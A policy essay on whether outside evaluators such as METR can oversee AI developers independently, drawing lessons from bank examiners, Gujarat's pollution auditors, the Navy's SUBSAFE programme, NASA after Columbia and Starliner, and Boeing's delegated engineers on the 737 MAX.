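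The public still has to trust that Anthropic's records were complete, that its employees were candid, and that METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly. Evaluators disagree about how much the public should have to take on trust. Apollo thinks an outside team can examine sensitive records and report only its conclusion, which would make claims by a developer more credible without exposing the developer's secrets. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible.

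Apollo's approach works well for precise questions. If a developer says that its monitors cover every internal use of a model, an evaluator can check and answer yes or no. Cotra objects that the most important questions about losing control of AI are not this precise. Scientists have no settled method for measuring the risk, so a verdict that it is low depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement. If the evidence is public, scientists outside the industry can reach their own view, rival developers can copy methods that work, and everyone can see whether an evaluator was competent or just friendly to the developer.

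Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this ideal. METR did not publish the prompts or code behind its analysis, but Cotra wrote that a careful reader's interpretation would be about as good as Cotra's own. The same was not true of the Anthropic assessment, which came out six weeks later. METR learned more at Anthropic but could show readers less of the evidence, because a developer that lets an evaluator see its most valuable secrets has more to redact.

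Developers could reduce the problem by showing the full report to public officials who agree to keep it confidential. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy. Anthropic refused on 4 December 2026, saying the missing details could help other developers if they became public. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that this was a reason not to publish the details, but said Anthropic could still show them to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

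Members of Byrne's committee would need expert help to judge the data, and each new reader adds some risk of a leak. But they could at least see whether METR's conclusions followed from its evidence, and unlike METR, they answer to voters. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would turn a similar request into a legal order.

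## Do reviewers who work inside stay independent?

Some of METR's staff now work alongside the Anthropic employees whose work they assess. Evaluators in that position might come to share the company's assumptions, avoid upsetting its employees, or hope for a job there. Embedded evaluators at AI companies are too new for anyone to have measured how often this happens. But Amodei compared them with the examiners who work inside banks, and economists have studied bank examiners for years.

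An examiner can fail by missing a danger, or by finding it and doing too little about it. Better access helps examiners find dangers but may do nothing to make them act on what they find.

### How resident examiners work

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervises national banks and keeps a team of examiners in the buildings of the largest ones all year. The examiners are government employees, and the bank can't dismiss them or choose their replacements. Banks pay for them indirectly, through the fees that the OCC collects from all the banks it supervises. But no bank pays an examiner's salary, whereas Boeing pays the engineers who sign findings for the aviation regulator.

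The law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, but they spend much of their time reading internal risk reports and meeting managers. When they find a weakness, they usually begin with a written demand to fix it, called a "matter requiring attention". They also rate each bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can stop a bank from expanding. If the bank still doesn't fix the problem, the agency can issue a formal order, impose a fine or remove managers, but examiners need their superiors' approval for these steps.

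Bank examiners' ratings and most of their demands are confidential, and the bank may not disclose them either. To limit capture, the OCC moves the head of each resident team after about five years, and senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have examined.

METR's staff at Anthropic have some of the access bank examiners have but none of their legal protection. If resident examiners often fail even with that protection, embedded evaluators will probably do worse without it.

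### The London Whale

In early 2012, traders at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, bet heavily on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the man placing the bets the London Whale. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its inquiry, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March 2013.

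The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan, but they did not know how large the bank's bets had become. The portfolio holding those bets tripled to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. JPMorgan left the portfolio's figures out of its routine reports to the OCC and answered questions with general assurances. The examiners learned how serious the problem was from press reports in April.

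So the examiners' main failure was missing a danger they had the means to find. The investment office broke the bank's own risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year, and reports that reached the OCC recorded some of the breaches. The subcommittee criticised the agency for not investigating them, for not noticing that data had disappeared from the reports, and for tolerating the bank's resistance to its requests. In 2010 the OCC had told the investment office to document its decisions better, but the agency did not follow up after the head of the office objected strongly.

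The examiners had a legal right to see every record, but it did little good because they relied on the reports the bank chose to send. Evaluators at an AI company could make the same mistake, even with an employee's access to its systems.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had supervised the bank jointly with the state, under authority delegated by the Federal Reserve Board in Washington.

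The Board asked staff who had not supervised the bank to find out what had gone wrong. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to their report, these reviewers had full access to the supervisory record and could interview the staff involved. The *Preface* also warns that the reviewers wrote with the benefit of hindsight and had less than seven weeks. The Board published many supervisory documents that it would normally have kept secret.

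The Federal Reserve (2023) criticized its own supervisors harshly, though an agency investigating itself has good reason to be gentle. It blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and did not do enough about the problems they found.

The supervisors' failure to act was probably the more serious one. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved safety warnings when it collapsed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*. It had failed its own tests of whether it could raise enough cash in a crisis, and had removed some of its protection against rising interest rates. PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* (2023) reported that supervisors saw the problems growing but were unwilling to be hard on the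 bank's managers.

This looks like capture, but the Federal Reserve's leaders had also encouraged supervisors to be cautious about challenging banks. Congress loosened the rules for banks of this size in 2018. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* explains that the Board then changed its own policies in ways that lowered standards and promoted "a less assertive supervisory approach". The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision had not evolved with the bank's risks. An examiner can be independent of the bank and still hold back because the agency's leaders want fewer confrontations.

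### Two examiners for the same bank

Official inquiries usually follow disasters, so they can't show how lenient examiners are in ordinary years. Comparing strict examiners with lenient ones is also difficult, because agencies may send their strictest people to the worst banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* by studying banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. This let them compare the ratings that both kinds of examiner gave the same bank under the same rules.

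Agarwal and colleagues studied banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Examiners reviewed each bank every 12 or 18 months. They found that federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal examiners. A change of examiner doesn't affect whether borrowers repay, so the banks were probably admitting losses they would otherwise have hidden or postponed.

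Agarwal and colleagues also found more bank failures in states whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones. This comparison between states is weaker evidence than the comparison within each bank, because states differ in many other ways.

In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues thought that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. A year later, they instead pointed to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. A state official may hesitate to restrict a bank that lends to half the businesses in a town, even with no hope of a job at the bank. Governments that want AI companies to invest in their countries could be similarly reluctant to restrict them.

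*Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the same rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis. Its reasoning is that banks identified as troubled early in the crisis were likely to face more scrutiny for the rest of it. If so, an examiner's leniency at the start can affect how closely later examiners look at the same bank.

### When examiners leave

If working near a bank corrupted examiners badly enough, removing them would do little harm. The federal government accidentally tested this in 1983, when it moved a regional office that supervised savings and loan associations (thrifts), which mostly made home loans, from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of 48 supervisory employees left rather than move, and that most of the others were junior administrators. Two field agents remained to watch almost 500 institutions.

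In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) compared changes at these thrifts with changes at thrifts in other regions over the same period. The rules were identical everywhere, so a difference could reflect the loss of examiners. The thrifts that lost their examiners made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent institutions.

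In 1986 the government sent in 250 examiners and other supervisory staff from around the country, and Kandrac and Schlusche found that the additional risk-taking stopped. They found none of these patterns at otherwise similar institutions that had a different supervisor. That makes it much less likely that the cause was instead the Texas economy, which boomed and then suffered when oil prices collapsed that year.

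Closures among the OCC's more than 60 field offices were a milder version of the same test, because banks kept a supervisor but it was farther away. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) explains that local staff may learn more about a bank but may also treat it too gently. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after an office closed, the banks it had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same area at the same time, all of which made them more likely to fail.

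A second study of office closures, *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage), found that affected banks had larger loan losses and failed more often in the 2008–09 crisis. Nearby supervisors had made banks recognise losses sooner, restricted large payouts, and given advice that raised banks' returns for the risk they took.

Staff in nearby OCC offices and state examiners were both local and could get to know the banks well, but the OCC staff restrained the banks while the state examiners were lenient. This is probably because the OCC staff answered to Washington, while the state examiners answered to a state government with a stake in the local economy. An evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices may therefore be more independent than a distant official whose government wants Anthropic to build a data centre.

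None of these studies measured capture directly. Some nearby examiners may well have been too friendly with the banks, but banks still took more risk without them. An office in the same city also brings less close contact than a desk in the same building, so the studies only partly address the worry about METR.

Closer supervision does not have to make a company less successful. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compared these banks with similar banks in other districts that received less. The closely watched banks had safer loans and steadier results, without lower growth or profit.

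### The revolving door

Karpf expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the companies they review. Evidence from banking casts some doubt on whether hoping for such a job makes reviewers lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the prospect of jobs in banking explained state examiners' leniency. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced regulators' careers through their CVs and found that regulators left for private jobs more often when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency, they would probably leave less often at those times. Banks may instead want to hire people who understand complicated rules, which would give regulators a reason to learn the rules well, and perhaps to make them complicated.

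Evidence from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, is more worrying. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied analysts who left to join companies they had rated. Before leaving, these analysts gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies' ratings would suggest, but did not inflate their ratings of other companies.

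Like those analysts, AI evaluators have few possible employers. An evaluator who wants to keep working on frontier models has perhaps a dozen, compared with thousands for a bank examiner, and may already have reviewed several of them. If a developer under review offers an evaluator a job, the evaluator should therefore be removed from that work immediately, and their recent findings should be re-examined.

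### Orders from above

American officials have recently been narrowing what bank examiners may object to. In 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed a rule to remove reputation risk from supervision. This is the risk that bad publicity will drive away a bank's customers or investors. Supporters say the idea is vague and that examiners used it to push banks into dropping lawful but unpopular customers. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Comment on Proposed Rule* that examiners should be free to consider every risk to a bank.

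In October 2025 the same two agencies proposed that examiners issue "matters requiring attention" mainly for problems that could seriously damage a bank's finances. That autumn the Federal Reserve also told its supervisors to concentrate on such problems, and it announced plans to cut the Board's supervision staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026.

Supporters of these changes can point to Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed with 31 warnings still open. A shorter list might have drawn more attention to the bank's exposure to interest rates. But the thrifts that Kandrac and Schlusche studied took more risk when they had fewer examiners, so on this evidence the staff cuts are harder to defend than the narrower focus. Any AI agency whose inspectors worked inside developers could face similar changes after an election.

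### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

Licensed verifiers would have a more direct conflict of interest than bank examiners do, because developers would choose and pay them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors.

Since 1996 the state had required its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured what came out of the chimneys and drains. The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to take away the licence of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But much of the auditors' work went unchecked. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

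Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial. It covered all 473 plants that were subject to these private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. The researchers changed four things for the others:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
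2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

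Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| The same, in the independent checks | 19% | 14% |
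| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of particle readings were over the limit, while independent checks found that 59 per cent were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from choosing more honest auditors.

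About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from about 57 to 60 per cent, which could be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It closed plants, threatened to close them or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to a severe penalty. A fully independent AI evaluator might likewise have little effect on a developer that expects no consequences from a bad report.

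Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors did report noticeably higher pollution as soon as accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since auditors could have kept the extra money and still made up their readings. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

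### With only a few qualified reviewers

Central payment would be the easiest of these changes to copy, because it needs no more reviewers. It would matter most under a law like the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers hire their own verifiers. It would help METR less than a legal right to stay for a fixed term would, because METR already refuses developers' money.

Random assignment is harder when there are few auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and they offered to do more audits than the researchers needed. If only three bodies can assess a frontier developer, and one has a conflict of interest, only two are left for the lottery. An official could instead appoint one of them, provided the developer had no say. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's affairs takes a lot of work, as it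 does with AI companies. They also note that auditors in a small market may have more reason to protect their reputations, but warn that this has not been enough in American finance.

Repeat checks may work better for AI than for pollution, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. University researchers or government institutes could rerun many of the technical tests, so the second team need not come from the same small group of evaluators. Repeating a fifth of METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic would take about 28 person-days, plus time to learn the company's systems. Interviews are harder to repeat, because employees will remember what they said the first time.

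Bonuses for accuracy work only where somebody can find out the right answer. A second team can check whether a model broke into a test network, but it has no comparable way to check whether a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe was the correct estimate. Paying evaluators to agree with each other on such questions would discourage the dissent that regulators most need to hear.

Rotation and waiting periods worsen the shortage of evaluators. An evaluator who leaves after a year takes away months of knowledge about one company, so it makes sense to follow the OCC and rotate only the head of the team. If METR's staff each had to wait a year before joining any of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report, many would have almost nowhere else in industry to use their skills, and some would never become evaluators. Paying them during the waiting period would help. Relying on rotation alone would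 be risky, since the Gujarat auditors filed false reports despite a three-year limit.

None of these measures would have done much for Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors had already recorded many of its problems, but a deadline for fixing them might have helped. If an AI developer has not fixed a serious fault within, for example, 60 days, the law could require the finding to go automatically to a senior official, who would have to order a remedy or sign a statement explaining why none was needed. This would take no extra evaluators, but the trigger would have to be chosen carefully. American law already requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, yet Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed. A deadline tied to the evaluator's own unresolved findings would not depend on choosing the right threshold in advance.

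## Does independent engineering review inside an organisation work?

Engineers who review designs for their own employer have less protection than bank examiners. Their managers can reassign them, cut their budgets or pass them over for promotion, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

The US Navy, NASA and Boeing have all relied on independent reviewers among their own engineers to approve designs that could kill people. The three organisations differed in whether a reviewer's refusal stopped the project and whether the reviewer still had a career afterwards.

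### Submarine safety after Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause. The Navy believes that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, that salt water shorted the electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and that ice then blocked the air system meant to bring the boat to the surface.

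Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found that 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have failed the test. But the yard ran the tests on the condition that they did not delay the vessel, so the inspectors couldn't keep it in dock to have the remaining joints checked.

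The shipyard that built the Thresher was much stricter about the reactor than about the rest of the submarine. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, the admiral who led the court of inquiry testified that workers treated the design criteria for non-nuclear parts as goals, not requirements, and deviated from them to finish on time.

Within two months the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme whose only purpose is to keep water out of submarines and to get them back to the surface if water comes in. The Navy identifies the structures and components on each boat that matter for this, and applies the programme's rules only to them. Separate safety programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

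Under SUBSAFE, three offices share power over each submarine. The programme manager handles cost, schedule and delivery. The technical authority sets the safety requirements, and only its engineers can approve an exception to them. Each of these engineers holds a formal warrant for a particular subject and is personally accountable for decisions about it. A safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does the work. A programme manager who is running late can't relax a requirement, because only the technical authority's engineers can do that, and they aren't responsible for the delivery date. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls this arrangement a separation of powers and presents SUBSAFE as an example of a successful safety programme.

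Certifying a new submarine works roughly like this:

1. The Navy writes the safety requirements into the design and construction contracts.
2. Workers sign a record of each safety-critical job as they do it, including the materials, welds and test results. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence. Without them it won't certify the work, however well somebody did it.
3. Independent reviewers check the records, and auditors inspect a sample of the work and the installed equipment.
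4. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the technical authority and the safety office in the room. Any of the three can stop the process until somebody resolves a problem.
5. The submarine goes to sea for trials, and the Navy reviews it again before letting it operate without restrictions.

The controls continue after delivery. Anyone who later opens a certified system has to sign for the work they plan to do and for having restored the system properly. Auditors also visit the shipyards, engineering offices and the Navy's own headquarters to check how they work.

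A reviewer in this system can therefore issue a binding refusal. All three offices belong to the same naval command, so the Navy achieved this without outsiders.

### How much SUBSAFE explains

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

The comparison makes the programme look a little more effective than it was, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats, and accidents had already become rarer by the time Thresher was lost. After the Second World War the Navy lost Cochino to a battery explosion in 1949 and Stickleback to a collision in 1958.

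| Period | Submarines lost outside combat | Losses per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1915–1963 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 1946–1963 only | 3 | 1.7 |
| 1964–2026, not certified | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1964–2026, certified | 0 | 0 |

Of the three post-war losses, only Thresher was clearly the kind of accident SUBSAFE exists to prevent. That is one such accident in 18 years. If such accidents had continued at that rate, the expected number over the next 63 years would have been about three and a half, and the chance of none about 3 per cent. A rate based on one accident is very rough, but SUBSAFE probably saved at least one crew.

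It is harder to know which part of the programme saved them. The Navy made the safety office an independent organisation only in 1985, so its independence cannot explain the clean record of the previous 22 years. Strict requirements, signed records and audits may have mattered most.

The Navy strengthened the office because the programme had become lax. A review in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and people had again begun to treat standards as goals, as shipyard workers had before Thresher. Auditors noticed the problem, which did not show in the loss figures because no certified submarine had sunk in the meantime. Sullivan had final authority over SUBSAFE's requirements, so he was in effect praising his own programme to Congress, but he also told it about this episode.

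The programme also depends on honest records. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud over steel for submarine hulls. Prosecutors said she had falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches since 1985. The foundry's managers didn't find out until 2017, when a colleague noticed altered test cards. No hull had failed, but the Navy's reviewers had been checking partly falsified records for three decades. An independent laboratory that repeated a random sample of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, might have caught her much sooner.

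### What NASA built after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for military images of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests.

That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that schedule pressure had affected managers' decisions. NASA was trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to that date. The board also found that engineers worried about the foam had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. The shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety work, so the safety staff depended on the people they were meant to check.

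After studying SUBSAFE, the board recommended that NASA create a similar independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. The board said headquarters should fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA at first followed the Navy's pattern, giving its chief engineer the authority and appointing warrant holders. Within a few years it moved much of the authority to senior engineers at its field centres, with parallel authorities for safety and for astronauts' health. It also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which still independently tests high-risk projects, according to NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update*.

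These reviewers' pay doesn't depend on the programme, so they can object without losing their jobs. But their objections don't always stop work. Disputes go up through senior managers, and NASA's rules have allowed a programme manager to proceed at risk in the meantime, whereas under the Navy's SUBSAFE programme the submarine stays in port until the dispute is settled.

NASA's advisory reviews have also lost some of their independence. After the Columbia accident, the agency required a standing review board of experts to assess each big project at set milestones. An office with its own staff ran the boards until 2015, when NASA disbanded the office by memorandum and gave its job to the directorates that run the projects. *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, called this a potential conflict of interest. NASA created a post in 2022 to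 support the boards, but it came with a team of six, no budget of its own and no authority over the directorates.

The inspector general surveyed people who had served on the boards. Five of 23 chairs and 12 of 109 ordinary members said that NASA staff had pressured them to change scores or recommendations. Seven members said the pressure came from their own chair. Late or missing information was a more common complaint, and 59 of 125 respondents said it had harmed the quality of a review. A project manager who can't overrule a board can still weaken its review by sending information late, such as budget figures the day before the meeting.

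### Starliner

In June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts to the space station in Starliner, a capsule built by Boeing. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and for a while the capsule could not move towards the station. The crew and mission control recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA then spent the summer arguing over whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule.

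NASA's investigation of the flight, released in February 2026, gives an unusually frank account of how the technical authorities fared. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces a passage saying that the leaders of NASA's Commercial Crew Program and of Boeing seemed to have settled on bringing the crew back in Starliner before hearing everyone's views. The technical authorities and other NASA departments felt that their input was "undervalued or ignored", and the programme did the extra analysis they wanted only after more senior officials intervened. One interviewee compared opposing the programme to "pushing a rock uphill".

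The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some staff thought NASA was again asking engineers to prove a spacecraft unsafe instead of asking its builder to prove it safe. Roberto, who studied the Columbia accident with two colleagues, thinks leaders discouraged dissent about ambiguous risks on Starliner, as they had on Columbia.

In August 2024, though, NASA decided to send Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. The Space Review reported at the time that officials called the decision unanimous. Steve Stich, who ran the programme, said it hadn't been "a yelling screaming kind of meeting", but people told the investigators that there had been yelling in meetings. Both accounts may be right, since Stich was describing the discussions about the final decision and the investigators asked about the whole summer.

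Starliner landed safely, so a crew would have survived. But another thruster failed on the way down, leaving a single backup for one direction of control. If that backup had failed too, the spacecraft would have been lost with anyone aboard.

The reviewers got their way while the spacecraft was in orbit, but the process was slow and unpleasant. Unlike Columbia's engineers, they had the advantage of another spacecraft that could bring the astronauts home. Some interviewees suspected that managers who had worked on the shuttle accepted risks because they were used to having no alternative.

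Internal review did much worse before the launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first flight in 2019 had already shown that they might exceed their approved temperature range. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. Its rules require the technical authorities to agree to risks like this, so they presumably did. According to SpaceQ (2026), the report also found that the design of the engines that bring the capsule out of orbit had never met the requirement to keep working after any two failures, and that nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed launch.

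Reviewers can't reject a design flaw they don't know about. NASA had hired Boeing to provide a transport service and deliberately played a small part in developing the capsule. Aerospace America quotes the investigators' conclusion that this left NASA without the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft confidently. NASA also wanted a second company that could fly astronauts, and sometimes put that goal ahead of technical concerns. Schedule pressure also meant there was rarely a good time to propose a long series of tests. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the planned launch was less than six months away.

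NASA also failed to declare an official mishap or close call while the capsule was in orbit. A declaration would have made it clearer who was in charge of the response. NASA's safety panel now wants such declarations to be mandatory, SpaceQ reports. The panel is also worried about staffing because NASA expects to end 2026 with about 15,000 employees, its smallest workforce since 1960.

The technical authorities' position looks stronger now that what went wrong is widely known. No astronauts will fly in Starliner until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026), but that delay came only after a public embarrassment.

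### How Boeing employees sign for the government

Unlike the Navy's or NASA's reviewers, some Boeing engineers sign findings on behalf of an outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has delegated work in this way for decades. Under an older arrangement, it chose individual engineers and dealt with them directly. Since 2009, Boeing has run an authorised unit whose members it selects and manages, under FAA supervision. At the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had roughly 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had a few dozen staff.

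A new aircraft design goes through these steps:

1. Boeing applies for approval, and the FAA and Boeing agree on which safety regulations apply.
2. Boeing writes certification plans that explain how it will show compliance with each regulation.
3. The FAA decides which plans it will check itself and which it will delegate.
4. On a delegated plan, Boeing engineers do the analysis and tests. A member of the authorised unit reviews their work and signs a finding of compliance.
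5. The FAA checks the items it kept and issues the certificate.

A regulator can delegate more of the review as a project goes on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

There are good reasons to delegate. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American passenger airlines also had no major fatal crash from 2009 to 2025, and the FAA delegated work throughout that period, though better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control deserve some of the credit.

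### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the first design, MCAS acted only at high speed and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and made it rely on a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

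It did so on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The transportation committee of the House of Representatives published its investigation in September 2020. It found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, and that some of the delegated engineers had known about it:

- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Four delegated engineers knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.
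- In 2013 Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, since calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A delegated engineer agreed.
- In 2017 Boeing learned that an alert meant to warn pilots about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. A delegated engineer accepted a plan to fix it in 2020, and the FAA learned of the fault only after the first crash.

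In December 2015, one of these engineers asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable" to the failure of a single sensor. Changing the design then might have prevented the accidents, but Boeing kept it.

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid such questions, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX's pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegated engineers who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Only 11 per cent of NASA's board members said they had felt pressured, though they were asked different questions.

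The FAA's own specialists could be overruled too. When they objected that the MAX's rudder cables lacked protection from an exploding engine, FAA managers sided with Boeing. Giving all the review work back to the government would not have changed that decision.

### Boeing's reviewers since the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each new member of a large manufacturer's unit. It forbids company staff to interfere with the members' work and lets members talk directly to FAA specialists. It also stops the FAA from delegating certification of a novel, safety-critical feature before the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react to it, a rule that might well have caught the problems with MCAS.

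The act set up a panel of experts to examine Boeing's safety culture, and in February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company. Boeing had reorganised its review unit so that members were less exposed to the managers whose projects they reviewed. The panel thought this was an improvement, but found that three years after the reform, managers could still retaliate against reviewers who said no, through pay and through the rankings that decide whom to lay off.

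A different safeguard failed while the panel was finishing its work. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, which fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX minutes after take-off. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reported in 2025 that four bolts had been missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to reach damaged rivets and had not recorded the job, so inspectors did not know to check that the bolts were back in place. The safety board blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, and criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix a recurring problem with its records.

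SUBSAFE's rule about reopening certified systems is meant to prevent unrecorded work. A worker must sign before touching a certified part of a submarine, and the submarine can't leave dock if the final signature is missing. Boeing also required a record of such work, but its aircraft could leave the factory without one.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. It said a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, after the member had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. This shows that a delegated engineer could still refuse and that the FAA could find out about the pressure, though the proposed fine is a small part of the price of one aircraft.

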